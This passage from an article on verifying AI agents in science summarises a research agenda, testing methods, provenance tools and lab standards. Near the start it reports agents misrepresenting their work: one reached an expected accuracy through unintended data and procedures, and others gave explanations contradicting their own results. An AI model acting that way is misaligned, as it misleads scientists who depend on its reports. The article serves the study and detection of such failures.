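Software engineers have begun to treat these failures as a research field. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (Twist, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) divides a study into six stages: intent, experimental design, implementation, execution, evidence and claim. It gives a documented failure for each. In one, an agent reproduced the expected accuracy of about 0.89 but used a different part of the data and a different procedure from those intended, so a check of the final number would not have caught the error. In another, agents in a particle-physics study gave explanations that contradicted their own results.

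Their agenda has five research directions:

- Keep an agent within the original question and method while it explores.
- Test scientific software when nobody knows the right answer.
- Control the decisions that agents make during a run.
- Trace evidence through to the final claim.
- Build benchmarks that show where a check failed.

For the second direction, a program can test a property that should hold whatever the answer is. In the furnace example, listing the samples in a different order shouldn't change the fitted percentage for sample 17. If it does, the program has detected a fault without needing the true percentage.

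Twist and colleagues plan to collect more failures with scientists from several fields, separate crashes from silent errors, and turn the failures into a benchmark of reproducible cases. The benchmark does not exist yet, but it could provide more realistic tests than errors that a check's designers invent. Twist and colleagues also say that current provenance tools don't link assumptions, data processing, evidence and conclusions from end to end.

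Recording a run is becoming easier. Flowcept and K-Dense BYOK are open source, and the Brookhaven team built its record from the messages and file edits of a general-purpose coding agent. Interpreting the record takes more effort. At Brookhaven, two model-based raters labelled each item, and three verifiers checked each proposed link between events.

Standards for instruments are also advancing. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point to SiLA 2, a standard that lets software communicate with laboratory devices from different manufacturers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a project on standards for modular autonomous laboratories. The National Science Foundation has a programme to build a network of remotely accessible laboratories with shared data standards, and the Department of Energy has called for proposals for reusable robotics test beds. The Genesis Mission,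 a US federal programme for AI in science, has working groups on data standards and model validation.

These programmes could spread common interfaces and records, but the roadmap describes no funder that requires error bars, rule checks or claim-level provenance. Its milestones are voluntary commitments that other programmes can adopt. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also want future benchmarks to report the overhead of verification, including its effect on energy use and delays. A laboratory could then compare the overhead of a check with the harm from the errors it prevents.
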